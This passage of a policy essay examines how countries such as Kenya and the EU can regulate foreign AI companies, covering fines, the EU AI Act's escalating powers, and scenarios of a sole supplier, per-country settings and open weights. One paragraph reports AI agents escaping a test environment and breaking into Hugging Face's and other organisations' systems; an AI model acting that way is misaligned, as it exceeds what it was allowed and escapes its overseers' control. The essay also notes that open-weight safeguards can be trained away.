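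Fines work better in this situation because they take money from the company without interrupting the service. But a fine only works if the company wants to stay in the country or has assets there that a court can seize. An AI company can serve Kenya from data centres abroad, with no staff in Nairobi whom the police could question.

A backup restores much of the lost power. If the same country could switch to an open-weight model within a few days, a month's block might cost it $50 million, and its government could threaten a block more credibly. A country that wants to regulate a foreign AI company therefore has to be able to manage without it for a while.

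### The EU's AI Act as a test

The European Union has the best chance of controlling a foreign AI company, and since 2 August 2026 it has had new powers to do so. They cover general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the powers escalate. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these aren't enough, it can have the model evaluated and ask for access to the source code. The last power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall its model.

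The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that such a fine could exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, although the maximum under the Digital Services Act is twice as high.

The power to evaluate a model could partly solve the problem that its answers are private. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts, who could question a model far more thoroughly than a researcher in Nairobi could. But the Commission may investigate only risks "at Union level", so it could not investigate a model that mistreated only Kenyans.

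The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It questioned roughly ten companies about safety and roughly twenty about copyright, and the recipients included Chinese firms as well as OpenAI and Anthropic (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

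The hardest case so far concerns Hugging Face, an American company whose website many people use to download open-weight models. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts doubt the Act applies, because it generally exempts testing before a model goes on sale. But a Commission official told reporters that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

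On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

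This is a modest start. The companies have answered the first questions, but by October the Commission had found no breach. It has had only four months, though, and under the Digital Services Act it took two years to fine X after opening the case against it. Staffing may also slow the Commission down. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people, while a study that Christoph cites recommends having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

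The power to withdraw a model works best against products that few people would miss. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Apple and Google the same day what they were doing about such apps in their stores. Removing the apps would cost the European economy almost nothing. But a company whose model ministries and banks relied on would know that withdrawing it would hurt Europeans badly.

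The Act offers even less help if a supplier stops serving Europe. The Commission has no power to order a company to keep a model running, and a fine could not have overridden the June order. Virkkunen seems to recognise the problem, as she told reporters that the most important thing was to speed up the development of European models so that Europe would not depend on Chinese or American ones.

People outside Europe may still gain from the Act. If the Commission persuaded a company to retrain a model so that it stopped helping hackers, Kenyans would probably get the safer version too, because training a separate model for Europe would be expensive. If the company instead added a filter on top of the model, it could apply the filter only in the EU.

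### A benevolent sole supplier

Suppose one American company supplies the whole world's AI. Its model is excellent in Swahili, everyone can afford it, and the company has never cut anyone off. Does a shopkeeper in Kenya who has been treated this well have anything to complain about?

Pettit would say that she does, because she could not stop the company from changing its mind. Lazar would still ask who had authorised the company to govern her. Abiri imagines nearly the same case and concludes that even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask what gives someone the right to rule them.

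If Kenyans happily accepted the company's rule, Abiri's objection would no longer apply, because he uses "legitimacy" to mean that people widely believe power to be rightful. Pettit, however, would consider the problem just as serious.

Foreign users also need the company's government to be benevolent, as well as the company itself. Suppose that each American administration has a 90% chance of leaving foreign users alone for its four-year term, independent of what the last one did. The chance that five in a row do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Over twenty years, foreigners would have a 41% chance of losing access or facing some other interference at least once. Someone who shares Lazar's concern with risk should find that worrying, even if every administration looks fairly safe when it takes office.

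### A model with settings chosen by each country

Now suppose the company lets each country decide how the model behaves there. Kenya's parliament debates what the model should say about elections, religion and medical advice, and the company applies the result to everyone in Kenya. The shopkeeper then has some say in the rules through a legislature she helps elect.

This arrangement fits two of Abiri's principles for making AI acceptable to the public: recognised local institutions should write the rules, and people should get reasons in a familiar form. Abiri also wants people to have an impartial way to challenge decisions, which the settings alone would not provide.

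A model run entirely by local choice would hurt people whose own governments are hostile to them. Kenya's parliament, for example, might tell the model to refuse gay people advice about their health or safety, and Myanmar's generals would choose what it told the Rohingya. The Oversight Board has sometimes protected people like these because Meta's rules did not come from their governments, and local choice would remove that protection.

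The company could set some minimum rights that no country may switch off, but then an American company would again be deciding which rights foreigners have. It would be better to take those rights from an international treaty, as the Oversight Board did. The company would still decide which settings to offer. Washington could still decide which countries got the model at all, and a country that lost access would gain little from local control over the answers.

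### A leading model whose weights anyone can download

Finally, suppose the company releases the weights of the best model in the world, and universities in Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo download copies. No American official can switch those copies off, and Kenyans can change how theirs behaves without asking anyone. For that version of the model, the domination Pettit worries about has largely ended, at least for people with the chips to run it.

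Kenyans would have no guarantee of getting the next version. If the company kept it to itself, their model would fall further behind each month, although they could keep using it for everything it already did well. A released model therefore protects people much better against sudden loss than against gradually falling behind. It would have kept van Staden's agents working through the June order.

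Releasing a model's weights also removes whatever protection the company's rules gave other people. Anyone with a copy can train the model to ignore its safeguards, and an attacker could use it against a Kenyan hospital as easily as the hospital could use it to find its own weaknesses. If a stranger used his own copy to write hundreds of false accusations against the shopkeeper's neighbour, the neighbour could ask Facebook to take them down, but no AI company could stop the stranger from writing more.
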